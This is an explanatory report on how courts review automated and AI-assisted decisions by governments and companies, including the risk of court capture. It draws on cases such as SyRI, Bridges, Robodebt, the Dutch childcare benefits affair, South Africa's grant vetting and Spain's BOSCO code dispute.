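# Judicial review of government and corporate AI decisions, and the risk that courts are captured

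## What does it mean for a court to review a decision about AI?

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. A judge reviewing a visa refusal asks whether the official had the legal power to refuse, followed a fair procedure, reached a conclusion that a reasonable official could reach and respected the applicant's rights. The judge does not decide whether the applicant deserved the visa. Most countries now have some version of judicial review. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) cites a count showing that the share of constitutions that let judges test government acts against the constitution rose from 38% in 1951 to 83% in 2011.

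Government and corporate decisions involving AI can end up before a judge. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to British government lawyers, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of government bodies were piloting or planning to use AI, though few had yet deployed it widely. Governments also regulate, buy from and sometimes punish the companies that build AI, and those companies make their own decisions, which affect millions of people.

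A court strong enough to stop a misuse of AI is also worth capturing. If judges can order a ministry to switch off a surveillance system, a government that controls the judges can keep the system running and have it declared lawful. That declaration is valuable because, as Landau and Dixon point out, opposition politicians, civil society groups and foreign governments often respect a court ruling when they would resist the same step from a president. Retaliation against courts also happens in democracies. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in American states, where politicians respond to adverse rulings by trying to bring courts into line. North Carolina legislators halved the chief justice's administrative budget despite an overall budget surplus, and Kansas politicians repeatedly tried to change how the state selects its judges.

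### Who decides, and under which law

Court cases about AI fall into three groups, depending on who made the decision and about what.

In many of these cases, a government has used AI to make a decision about a person, such as refusing a benefit, grading a visa application by risk or picking a taxpayer for audit. Lawyers call a decision automated when software makes it wholly or largely on its own, whether the software follows simple rules or runs a trained model. Such cases fall under administrative law (the rules that bind public authorities), as well as constitutional or human rights law, discrimination law and data protection law.

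A government may also make decisions about AI itself or an AI company, such as banning a model, denying a licence or excluding a supplier. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has sued the US government over treatment of this kind. Administrative law applies here too, but the claimant is a company with its own constitutional protections, such as free speech, and the dispute may depend on procurement law. Governments often defend these decisions on national security grounds, where judges tend to be cautious. The court may then have to consider whether the stated reason is a pretext that hides the real one.

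In the remaining cases, companies make decisions about their own systems or the people subject to them. For example, a developer releases a model that harms someone, a platform closes an account, or an employer's software rejects a job applicant. Judicial review in the strict sense does not cover these decisions, because it applies to public power. The claimant must rely on contract, tort (the law of wrongful harm), consumer protection, employment, data protection or company law, and the judge decides whether the company broke a specific duty. Katyal (2022) argues in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* that private companies can often escape statutory and constitutional obligations that bind government, and proposes extending the idea of judicial review to their systems. "Review" in this wider sense includes any court scrutiny of a company's decision, but the claimant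 starts with fewer rights to a fair procedure or an explanation than someone challenging a government decision.

The distinction between public and private is less clear when an agency buys its software. The agency's name is on the refusal letter, but the vendor holds the code and may claim it as a trade secret.

### One refusal, from the letter to the court order

Suppose an English council runs a disability grant. The statute requires a council officer to decide whether each applicant has a serious need for help at home. Ruth, who has an illness that comes and goes, applies. A model trained on past awards gives her a score of 41, below the threshold of 50. An officer clicks "accept" on the result, and Ruth receives a letter saying she does not qualify. The legal rules that apply to this invented case are largely the ones that Sales, who sits on the UK Supreme Court, sets out in his lecture.

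**Access to court.** Ruth needs standing, which means that the decision must affect her enough for the law to let her challenge it. Losing the grant easily meets that test. If the statute offers an appeal to a tribunal, she will normally have to try that first. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Effective Judicial Oversight* describes a similar sequence in Denmark, where appeals go to higher administrative bodies before they reach a court. Ruth must then apply promptly, and in any event within three months, and persuade a judge that her case is at least arguable. Three months is short if the letter never mentioned a model, and Sales thinks judges should be more willing to extend the deadline in such cases.

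**Grounds.** Ruth's lawyers might begin with legal power. Parliament gave this decision to an officer. English courts let authorised civil servants act in a minister's name, but Sales warns against assuming that this permission extends to software. Whether the decision was lawful therefore depends on what the officer did. It probably was if the officer read Ruth's file and treated the score as one piece of advice. An officer who clicked through hundreds of scores in an afternoon may have made no decision at all, or may have applied a policy so rigidly that no individual case could change the result, which lawyers call "fettering" the council's discretion. On Sales's account, using software could be lawful if the human exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the outcome, and considered all the relevant data.

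Ruth could separately complain that the procedure was unfair if she had no chance to explain that her illness fluctuates, or if nobody told her why she failed. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though a statute or basic fairness may require them in a particular setting. If the council gives its first full explanation after she sues, the judge will be wary, because officials tend to come up with reasons that support their decision once it is challenged. Sales would be somewhat more willing to accept late explanations of automated decisions, since the software often cannot produce reasons when the decision is made, but he wants judges to examine them closely when the responsible official cannot explain the score.

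Ruth could also argue that the decision was irrational, meaning outside the range of responses open to a reasonable authority. This is hard to prove. A harsh score would not be enough, though she might succeed if the model had counted her missed hospital appointments as proof of good health. If the refusal discriminated against her or interfered with another protected right, she can argue that it breached her rights. The court may then ask whether the interference was proportionate to its aim, which is usually a stricter test than irrationality.

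**Evidence.** Judicial review relies mostly on written statements, with little cross-examination and no routine exchange of documents. English courts depend on a duty of candour, which requires the council to disclose the relevant facts and its reasoning even where they hurt its case. This works tolerably well when a person made the decision and can describe it, but when a model made it, the council itself may not know how the decision was reached. Sales suggests that where there are signs of a systemic fault, judges could require the authority to explain how its system works, instead of leaving the claimant to prove the fault from outside.

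**Deference** is the weight a court gives to the judgment of the body whose decision it reviews, and it varies with the subject. Since the Supreme Court decided *Carolene Products* in 1938, American courts have largely deferred to legislatures on economic regulation while demanding stronger justification for laws that target minorities who cannot protect themselves through politics. Katyal bases her argument about AI on that distinction, because a model trained on unrepresentative data can disadvantage the same groups.

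Deference would matter to Ruth if she challenged the model as a whole. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that an unacceptable risk of unfairness is not enough to strike down a government policy. The judges held that testing for such a risk would intrude on the executive's role and draw courts into statistical exercises they are badly equipped to perform. Ruth would have to show that the council's policy will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases, which is much harder than challenging the refusal in her own case.

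A **remedy** is what the court orders once it finds a decision unlawful. The judge can annul the refusal, declare what the law is, order the council to do something, or issue an injunction forbidding it from doing something. Courts often award compensation in suits against companies, but less often in judicial review. After an annulment, the council usually has to decide again, and it may lawfully refuse Ruth a second time.

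If the model wrongly rejected thousands of people over several years, one applicant's successful challenge raises the question of whether the judgment reopens every file. Judges have declared that the law must be obeyed even if chaos follows, but Sales finds it hard to identify cases in which a court expected chaos and granted relief anyway. He suggests orders that give an authority time to repair a generally effective system without scrapping it, so the model can stay in use even when a claimant wins.

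**Compliance.** The council now has to do what the judge ordered. It must find the file, have an officer look at it properly, pay if payment is due and change the process for future applicants.

### Courts depend on others to carry out their orders

A court depends on the government to carry out its rulings, because a judge commands no police force and controls no budget, and nobody from the court will inspect the council's servers. Political scientists include this dependence in their definition of judicial independence. In *A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012*, Linzer and Staton (2015) distinguish autonomy from power. Judges have autonomy if their rulings reflect only their sincere view of the law and the record. They have power if they can also expect the government to carry out those rulings. Linzer and Staton doubt that anyone can measure autonomy alone, because judges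 who foresee defiance may soften their rulings to avoid it.

Danish governments have always complied with Supreme Court rulings, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators. Elsewhere, a court's influence depends on whether people with power want it to have any. Written rights also do little without advocacy groups, willing lawyers and legal aid, according to the political scientist Charles Epp, cited in *The New Constitutionalism and the Judicialization of Pure Politics Worldwide* (Hirschl, 2006). Ruth needs someone to bring her case, and probably someone to check a year later whether the council changed anything.

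Formal judicial independence consists of protections on paper, such as fixed budgets and difficult removal procedures, while actual independence is freedom from pressure in practice. A country can have many of these protections and still have very little actual independence.

### Judicialisation, entrenchment and capture

Judicialisation is the movement of political and policy questions from elected bodies and officials to courts. Hirschl uses the word for the spread of legal language and procedure into politics, the growth of ordinary rights and administrative cases, and the transfer to judges of what he calls mega-politics, such as disputed elections or the identity of a nation. Ruth's claim falls under ordinary administrative review, which Hirschl notes is mostly about process, not substance. But he also counts judicial scrutiny of executive powers over national security as mega-politics.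 A dispute over one AI supplier could therefore qualify if the government defends its decision as a security measure, even though the legal papers look like those of a contract case.

As courts decide more, rulers care more about who sits on them. Hirschl's *The Judicialization of Mega-Politics and the Rise of Political Courts* presents support from politicians as a precondition for courts taking on major political questions, and politicians can also withdraw that support.

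Entrenchment is the use of power to make its holder hard to remove. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, define it more broadly, to cover policies as well as people, as making political change more difficult than it otherwise would, or should, be. Some entrenchment is formal, like a gerrymandered electoral map or a statute that includes a ban on its own repeal. Some is indirect. In 2011, for example, Wisconsin's Republican legislature weakened public-sector unions, which had been helping to elect Democrats. Another indirect method is to move a decision to an institution friendly to one's allies, such as a court. Levinson and Sachs concede that the concept has unclear boundaries, since constitutions also entrench things and most people approve of that. Applying their definition therefore depends heavily on a judgment about how difficult political change should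 be.

A court is captured when an actor whose decisions it exists to check, such as a government or a company, controls it or has lasting influence over it. The actor may only want to win its cases, or it may want the court to help it stay in power. At the extreme, the second aim leads to what Landau and Dixon call abusive judicial review, in which courts issue decisions that intentionally attack the core of electoral democracy. A captured court could also rule against Ruth and everyone like her without affecting elections.

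### How to tell a captured court from one that is wrong

Suppose that Ruth loses. The judge may have been captured, but may also have made a mistake, deferred too much, failed to understand the model or held a conservative view of what courts are for. The ruling could read the same under any of these explanations, so an observer needs other evidence. The signs of capture in the table come from Landau and Dixon. The signs of the other explanations are inferences from how judges would behave if each were true.

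| Explanation | What an observer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Mistake | Errors favour different sides in different cases; higher courts remain free to correct them |
| Excessive deference | Judges openly give weight to the authority's view, and do so whichever party governs |
| Lack of expertise | Judges accept technical claims untested; results change when they hear an independent expert |
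| Conservatism | The ruling fits the judge's earlier opinions, including those that cost the government a case |
| Capture | Irregular removals or new selection rules for judges; odd procedure; broken precedent; doctrines that bind opponents and spare allies |

Procedure is often the most useful of these because outsiders can check it. In 2009 the Nicaraguan Supreme Court removed presidential term limits from the constitution, using procedures that no theory of deference explains. The court's president formally notified the judges of the vote after business hours, only those affiliated with the governing party heard about it informally, and pro-government substitutes took the absent judges' seats.

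A well-reasoned opinion is weaker evidence of a court's independence than one might expect. A captured court is useful to whoever controls it only while the public trusts it, so its judges have good reason to write careful, orthodox opinions. Pressure on judges can also stay hidden. When Burundi's Constitutional Court let the president run for another term in 2015, outsiders had little evidence of pressure until a judge who had fled reported death threats.

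A ruling against the government does not prove that a court is independent either. Linzer and Staton cite the finding that leaders sometimes prefer to have a court strike down a policy they never wanted. Because nobody can observe independence directly, they estimate it for 200 countries by combining eight indicators, most of them expert assessments. A ministry's win or loss in a single AI case is likewise weak evidence unless we also know how the court treats other litigants and what happens to judges who rule the other way.

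Some courts are hard to classify even with a long record. Between 2005 and 2015, Thailand's constitutional judges invalidated an election, removed three prime ministers and disqualified the country's largest party, and the military staged coups in 2006 and 2014. Some scholars call these rulings a judicial coup. Others think the judges sincerely, if clumsily, tried to contain a populist leader whom they saw as the greater danger. Landau and Dixon consider the long-term effect plainly antidemocratic but leave open what the judges intended. They also recognize that judges may uphold a bad decision out of prudence, hoping to keep the court intact for a worse one, and from outside this can look very much like fear.

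## What have courts done when governments automated decisions about people?

Judges in the Netherlands, Britain, South Africa and Australia have found automated government systems unlawful, and most of those systems were technically simple. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, used simple division to calculate debts. South Africa vetted applicants for a hardship grant by checking databases and bank deposits. SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, added up points, according to the government. Two of the disputes involved machine-learning models. Police in Wales used one to recognise faces, and Dutch tax officials used one to choose which childcare claims to check.

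### SyRI: a secret scoring system

Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, picked out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax administration, would ask the social affairs minister to run it, usually on one neighbourhood. An agency linked their files under pseudonyms, and the software gave each person points for risk indicators, with more for rarer ones. One indicator was receiving social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance for married couples. Anyone above a fixed cut-off became a potential hit. Inspectorate staff looked at the decrypted records, removed false positives and sent back the remaining names as "risk reports".

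Five civil society organisations and two writers sued in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. The judges ruled that the two writers and one of the organisations could not bring claims, but let the other organisations sue on behalf of the people whose interests they promote. The law gave people no right to be told that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report about them, so almost no one could have sued if the judges had allowed claims only from known victims.

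The claimants relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but much of their case failed. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, and it did not require proof that SyRI worked. It also declined to decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under EU data protection law.

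The government lost because nobody outside it could check the system. Officials called SyRI "a simple decision tree" but refused to reveal the indicators or the model, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. The judges assumed in the government's favour that SyRI did not use deep learning at that time, but noted that the legislation allowed it. They could not tell whether the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. This was a real possibility because officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The law also allowed the system to use 17 broad categories of data, and no independent body reviewed a project before it began. Together, the safeguards were too weak for the intrusion to be proportionate.

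On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the provisions authorising SyRI had no binding effect for the claimant organisations and those they represent. It refused to order the government to disclose the risk models or destroy the data. It also left in force the broader provision that lets the same public bodies pool data to combat fraud.

The government did not appeal, so the judgment is final, but IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* describes its immediate effects as limited. The government lost very little by giving up the SyRI name, because the system had achieved little. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that officials completed two of the five projects requested, and cites newspaper research from 2019 that found the projects had detected no new fraud cases.

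The judgment did not end the use of the method. Reporters obtained plans for later neighbourhood projects that used an algorithmic risk model to flag suspicious addresses, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* concludes that the government had quietly kept a slightly adapted SyRI running in some of the country's most vulnerable areas. The original claimants agreed, though no court has tested that conclusion. Journalists, rather than the court, brought about a second halt. After months of such reporting, the government announced that it would stop all neighbourhood-oriented projects to detect benefit fraud, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust*.

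Ministers proposed a wider data-sharing law within months of losing the SyRI case. In Privacy First's *SyRI coalition exhorts cabinet*, the claimants called it "Super SyRI" and asked the cabinet to split and delay it. The act took effect on 1 March 2025. Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) describes strict conditions for four existing partnerships concerned with care, safety, organised crime and money laundering. The act is narrower than the nickname suggests, but it shows that a government can respond to a ruling about missing safeguards by writing a new statute with more of them.

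### Bridges: facial recognition on a Cardiff street

South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned a crowd, and software turned each face into a set of numbers and compared it with a watchlist. If the similarity passed a threshold, an officer looked at both images and decided whether to stop the person. The system automatically deleted the biometric data of people who did not match. The software was a learned model that its developer had trained on a large collection of faces, and no officer could have written down the rule it followed.

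Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest outside an arms fair. Backed by the campaign group Liberty, he argued that the police had violated his privacy, data protection law and the duty of public bodies to consider equality. The High Court rejected his whole claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed much of that decision in August 2020.

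The appeal judges objected mainly to how much the rules left to individual officers. Police policy did not settle who could be put on a watchlist or where the cameras could be used, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law". The force's data protection assessment was deficient for related reasons. On equality, the police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer withheld details of its training data for commercial reasons, but the judges held that the force still had its own duty to check. The court did not find that the software was biased. It judged the effect of the scanning on Bridges to be slight and rejected his argument that it was disproportionate.

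Bridges won declarations that the police had acted unlawfully, and the force did not appeal. The ruling did not ban facial recognition. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, published national guidance on watchlists and locations in 2022, and the National Physical Laboratory tested the software's accuracy across demographic groups. South Wales Police and other forces then resumed using it. The ruling led to clearer rules and testing, both of which the judges had found lacking, and it also showed the police what to fix before expanding their use of the software.

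### South Africa: vetting by bank deposit

South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, when the pandemic had left millions without income. It paid R350 a month, later R370 (about US$23). The social security agency checked applicants against government databases and asked banks about the applicants' accounts. These checks did not require machine learning. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that the vetting could treat any bank deposit as income, including a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf.

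Under new regulations in April 2022, people could apply only online, and the bank check prevailed when it disagreed with a database. Applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal, so someone whom an old record wrongly listed as employed could not prove they had lost the job. The regulations also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350 a month. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April, according to the North Gauteng High Court's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Because several rules changed at once and applications roughly halved, these figures cannot show how many people the automated checks alone excluded.

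In 2023, the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a movement of grant recipients, sued in the public interest. According to the institute, 79 applicants supported the case with sworn statements. The two groups relied mainly on the constitutional right to social assistance, along with equality and dignity. By the hearing, the government's lawyers had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

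In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the claimants. He declared the regulations behind the automated bank and database checks unconstitutional, as Gaffley recounts, and held that one-off payments and gifts are not income. He also required the agency to accept applications in person. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that rejected applicants had to be allowed to submit new evidence and that the government had to fix late and missing payments. Twala also ordered the government to raise the grant and the income threshold progressively with the cost of living.

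That last part gave the government its best argument on appeal. Twala himself gave it permission to appeal the entire judgment, including the parts about applications and vetting, saying that a partial appeal would cause delay. Under South African law an appeal normally suspends the order, so the online system and monthly bank checks have continued.

GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the Supreme Court of Appeal hearing on 25 August 2026. Counsel for the Treasury said that expanding the grant would cost up to R139 billion a year and that Twala had intruded on the government's power over spending. The agency's lawyer said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". He admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said that those people could appeal. Jason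 Brickhill, for the claimants, replied that the online system would remain and that in-person applications would be an extra option for a minority of new applicants. He argued that if the government wanted fewer recipients, it should change the eligibility criteria openly instead of relying on barriers and faulty records.

On the vetting, Brickhill has the stronger argument, because a budget can justify a lower threshold but not counting a borrowed R500 as a wage. The judges reserved their decision, and although the claimants won earlier, applicants still face the system they challenged. The government has since extended the grant to March 2028 and is waiting for the ruling before it proceeds with a permanent income support policy, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

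### Robodebt: an average treated as proof

Australia's welfare agency had long compared what benefit recipients reported earning with what employers reported to the tax office. Officials used to investigate the mismatches. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the government automated the process and made recipients explain the mismatches online, sometimes for work done years before. If they did not reply or could not find old payslips, the system took their income from the tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the job, often the whole year. It then recalculated their benefits and issued a debt.

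The error arose because Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an annual total doesn't show. In an invented example, Sam earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job, and for the remaining 13 fortnights he earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. The example simplifies the real rule by assuming that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Tax office records show that Sam earned A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights.

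| For each fortnight on benefits | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Correct benefit | A$550 | A$100 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Sam reported everything honestly and owes nothing, but he receives a demand for A$5,850. The agency could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435. Averaging gives the right answer when someone earns the same amount every fortnight, but casual workers, who were among the most likely to need benefits, rarely do. Averaging can also hide a real debt. If a person on benefits all year earns nothing one fortnight and A$400 the next, in alternation, it understates the correct reduction in benefits by A$650.

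The scheme was legally defective because the government had to establish that a person owed money, and an average was not evidence of what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would be inconsistent with the legislation.

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was not a court but could replace an official's decision with its own. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. He and other members ruled similarly in further cases. The government did not appeal. It complied with each decision for the person concerned but kept sending notices to others. First-level tribunal decisions set no binding precedent and were not published, so other recipients and their lawyers were unlikely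 to learn about them. An appeal would have taken the issue to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its reasons, and could have led to the Federal Court. The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended later in 2017, which looks bad but does not prove retaliation.

Court proceedings faced a different obstacle, because the government could back down before a judge ruled. Victoria Legal Aid sued in early 2019 on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The government then recalculated her debt and reduced it to zero, which left little for a judge to decide. In Britain in 2020, campaigners challenged the visa-grading algorithm that Sales mentions, and the Home Office withdrew it before a court could rule. Backing down helps the claimant and may help everyone affected, but it leaves no judgment.

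Legal Aid found a second client, Deanna Amato. The agency had taken her tax refund to pay a debt of more than A$2,700, but when it checked her actual earnings, the debt came to less than two dollars. This time the case continued. By then the Solicitor-General had advised the government that averaging was unlawful. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and eight days later it agreed to Federal Court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid. The orders stated that the decision-maker had no material capable of showing that she owed the money. No court had ruled on the scheme after a contested hearing, and the government's concession made such a ruling unnecessary.

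The government repaid people only under further pressure. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. Later that year it settled a class action for another A$112 million. The judge who approved the settlement recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Class members later returned to court with new evidence of what officials knew, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

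In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, published a report that explained the delay. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had left the legal problem out of the proposal that went to cabinet. They misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the scheme's legality, and the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation did not uncover the deception. A law firm advised in 2018 that averaging had no legal basis, and the department left that advice in draft. The Commission also criticised the department for not acting on its tribunal losses, and recommended publishing first-level decisions with wider legal importance and tracking those that raised significant legal issues. The problem was well known inside government and recipients had won repeatedly, but no mechanism applied one person's win to everyone else.

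### The Dutch childcare benefits affair: when the court agreed

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, parents reached the highest administrative court, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, and it ruled against them for years. Robodebt therefore might not have ended sooner even if a senior court had heard an early case.

Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance in advance and must pay part of the cost themselves. The tax administration maintained that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any allowance. Suppose a family has childcare costs of €12,000, receives €10,000 and can prove only €1,500 of its own €2,000 share. A proportional calculation would require it to repay about €417, but the tax administration would demand all €10,000. It pursued many families in this way after labelling them fraudsters, sometimes because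 of a missing signature or the conduct of a childcare agency.

Software helped select these families. From 2013, the tax administration used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The model took into account whether applicants were Dutch citizens, a practice the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. But the amount demanded came from a human interpretation of a statute, not from the model. Parents contested that interpretation in court, mostly without knowing that a model existed. Lighthouse Reports later found the same algorithm in the neighbourhood projects that continued after the SyRI judgment.

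From the early 2010s, the Division held that the legislation did not permit a smaller demand. It abandoned that view on 23 October 2019, although Parliament had not amended the relevant provisions. It concluded that the same text allowed the tax administration to calculate the allowance in proportion to the costs parents had shown, and to consider their circumstances before recovering money. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the state, including the administrative courts, had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021.

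Both levels of court then reviewed their own conduct. A working group of district court judges reported in October 2021 that their courts had followed the Division for too long, even though the consequences for families were visible in the files. The courts had wanted parents in different cities to get the same answer, and had done too little to signal that the answer was unjust. In its own review, published the following month, the Division concluded that it had kept to the all-or-nothing line too long and could have changed course earlier. It had relied on the strict wording and history of the statute, and on the tax administration's account of what these required. In February 2022 the Division announced a more demanding test of whether official decisions are proportionate.

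Judges wrote these reviews about judges, which limits their value as evidence, but they are still useful because the judges had little to gain from admitting fault. The reviews describe excessive deference and misplaced loyalty to precedent, and nothing in them suggests capture. The Division was independent, open to claimants and well informed about the effects of its rulings, yet it upheld the demands for most of a decade.

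### What separated early correction from late correction

When an automated system can affect hundreds of thousands of people, the speed of a court's correction is best judged by how many people the system harms before it stops, rather than by how many years it lasts. SyRI had been in legislation for six years when the court ruled, while Robodebt fell little more than three years after its full launch. SyRI still counts as the earlier correction because officials had completed only a few projects, whereas Robodebt had already reached hundreds of thousands of people.

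Who sued, and what they challenged, made a large difference. In the SyRI and South African cases, organisations challenged the rules, and Bridges, though an individual, challenged the police's whole practice with professional backing. None of these claimants had a debt that the government could cancel to end the case. Most people caught by Robodebt or the childcare clawbacks were defending themselves against a particular demand for repayment. Some had no lawyer, and many blamed themselves for lost paperwork. A challenge to one demand can still succeed, as Amato's did, but only if the claimant has support and the government does not settle first.

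The kind of fault also mattered. The court in The Hague and the Court of Appeal both ruled on missing safeguards, which a judge can identify by reading the rules. The Hague court did not have to find that SyRI discriminated, and the Court of Appeal did not have to find that the police software was biased. Dutch parents needed judges to reject an established interpretation of a statute, which was harder. Technical complexity explains little of the delay, since the two slowest corrections concerned a division by 26 and an all-or-nothing rule, both simple enough for a judge to work through by hand.

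Governments responded differently to losing. The Dutch government and South Wales Police accepted public judgments that applied to their systems as a whole, while the Australian government treated its tribunal losses as isolated cases for more than two years.

### Ended, repaired or replaced

| System | Type | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Points-based rules, on the government's account | Ended by judgment; reporters found a close variant still in use, which the government later stopped |
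| South Wales facial recognition | Learned model | Repaired with new policies and testing, then expanded |
| South African grant vetting | Database and bank-deposit checks | Declared unconstitutional; still running during the appeal |
| Robodebt | Simple averaging | Ended by government concession; refunds and compensation followed |
| Dutch childcare clawbacks | Legal rule, with a learned model selecting cases | Rule reversed by the court that had upheld it; compensation followed |

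Robodebt comes closest to being fully resolved, but the welfare agency that ran it kept estimating people's income after the scheme ended. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the agency had for years used another unlawful method, spreading the wages on a payslip across fortnights without establishing when the person had earned them. Newer payroll reporting now gives the agency figures from each pay run, so it has much less reason to estimate.

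None of these rulings held that governments may not automate decisions. Judges objected to secrecy, overly broad discretion, unreliable evidence and the lack of a fair way to correct mistakes, and a determined agency can fix all of these while keeping the software. Keeping it is often right, since 15 million grant records need some automated processing. But because the software can stay, a judgment has the most lasting effect when someone keeps checking on the agency afterwards. In the Netherlands, reporters did this and had to obtain the project plans themselves.

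## What stops a judge from testing a decision made by software?

Most people who receive an official letter have no reporters to investigate it for them. To get a ruling, a claimant must find out that software was involved, show a right to sue, overcome claims of secrecy and keep the dispute from ending before judgment. Even then, the software may have produced no reasons for a judge to examine.

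### Finding out and being allowed to sue

The letter refusing Ruth's disability grant does not mention a model. Data protection law might help her find out, but only in some cases. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since 5 February 2026, UK law has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. People can obtain information about such a decision, respond to it, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. These rights do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them. Ruth's council would say the officer's click was meaningful involvement. To dispute that, she would need to know how the officer treated the score, which is the kind of information she is trying to get.

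A similar gap exists when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency, sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been turned down by a lender asked SCHUFA to explain. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lender had made the decision, though a lender would struggle to explain a score it did not calculate. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the court did not settle how much the agency must reveal.

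Standing is difficult to establish when people cannot tell that they were affected. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups lacked standing to challenge a secret surveillance programme because they could not prove that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so soon. The European Court of Human Rights was more generous in *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). It let an editor challenge Russia's phone-interception laws without proof that anyone had tapped his phone, because Russian law gave him no effective way to find out. Someone who suspects that a secret risk score exists has a much better chance under the European approach. The judges in The Hague went further and let organisations sue over SyRI on behalf of others.

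### Secrecy claims by governments

An authority that admits to using software may still refuse to show how it works. The Dutch government refused to disclose how SyRI worked. Spanish officials refused a similar request on grounds of security and intellectual property, and the dispute lasted almost seven years.

Spain subsidises electricity for poorer households. Electricity suppliers enter each applicant's details into BOSCO, government software that shows whether the applicant qualifies, does not qualify or could not be checked. It gives no reasons when an applicant does not qualify. Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, asked for the source code in 2018. The national transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results, but not the code.

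Two courts upheld the refusal. They accepted a ministry official's evidence that attackers could search the code for an unknown flaw and use it to reach tax and social security records and mine cryptocurrency on government machines. Civio (2025) calls these arguments bizarre, and the cryptocurrency example seems remote. The risk to personal data is more serious, since the system handles information about disability and domestic violence.

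In September 2025, however, Spain's highest court ordered the government to hand over BOSCO's code. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Tribunal Supremo held that officials cannot refuse access merely by saying that disclosure makes software more vulnerable. That is true of any program, so the argument would keep all public code secret. Officials had not described the particular risk well enough, and outside scrutiny can help find and repair flaws. The judges gave intellectual property less weight because the state owns BOSCO and does not sell it. They also considered that one coding error would affect every applicant in the same position. A general explanation of the program was not enough, because nobody could use it to check that the code matched the regulations.

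### A case that may end before the judge can rule

Courts usually refuse to decide a moot case, one in which the dispute no longer exists. Australian officials used this rule when they reduced Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt to zero. American courts make an exception when a defendant voluntarily stops the disputed conduct, unless the defendant shows that it is unlikely to start again. A lawsuit over US personnel records shows how long arguments over this exception can take. That case concerns access to data, not AI, but an agency could respond the same way to a challenge to its software.

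In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary organisation meant to modernise federal technology. MeriTalk reports that over the next six weeks, the government's personnel office gave 20 people working for DOGE access to at least 14 systems. Most of these systems held personal information, and together they covered tens of millions of current, former and prospective employees. Federal workers and their unions sued in February. In June 2025 Judge Denise Cote granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects claimants while a case continues.

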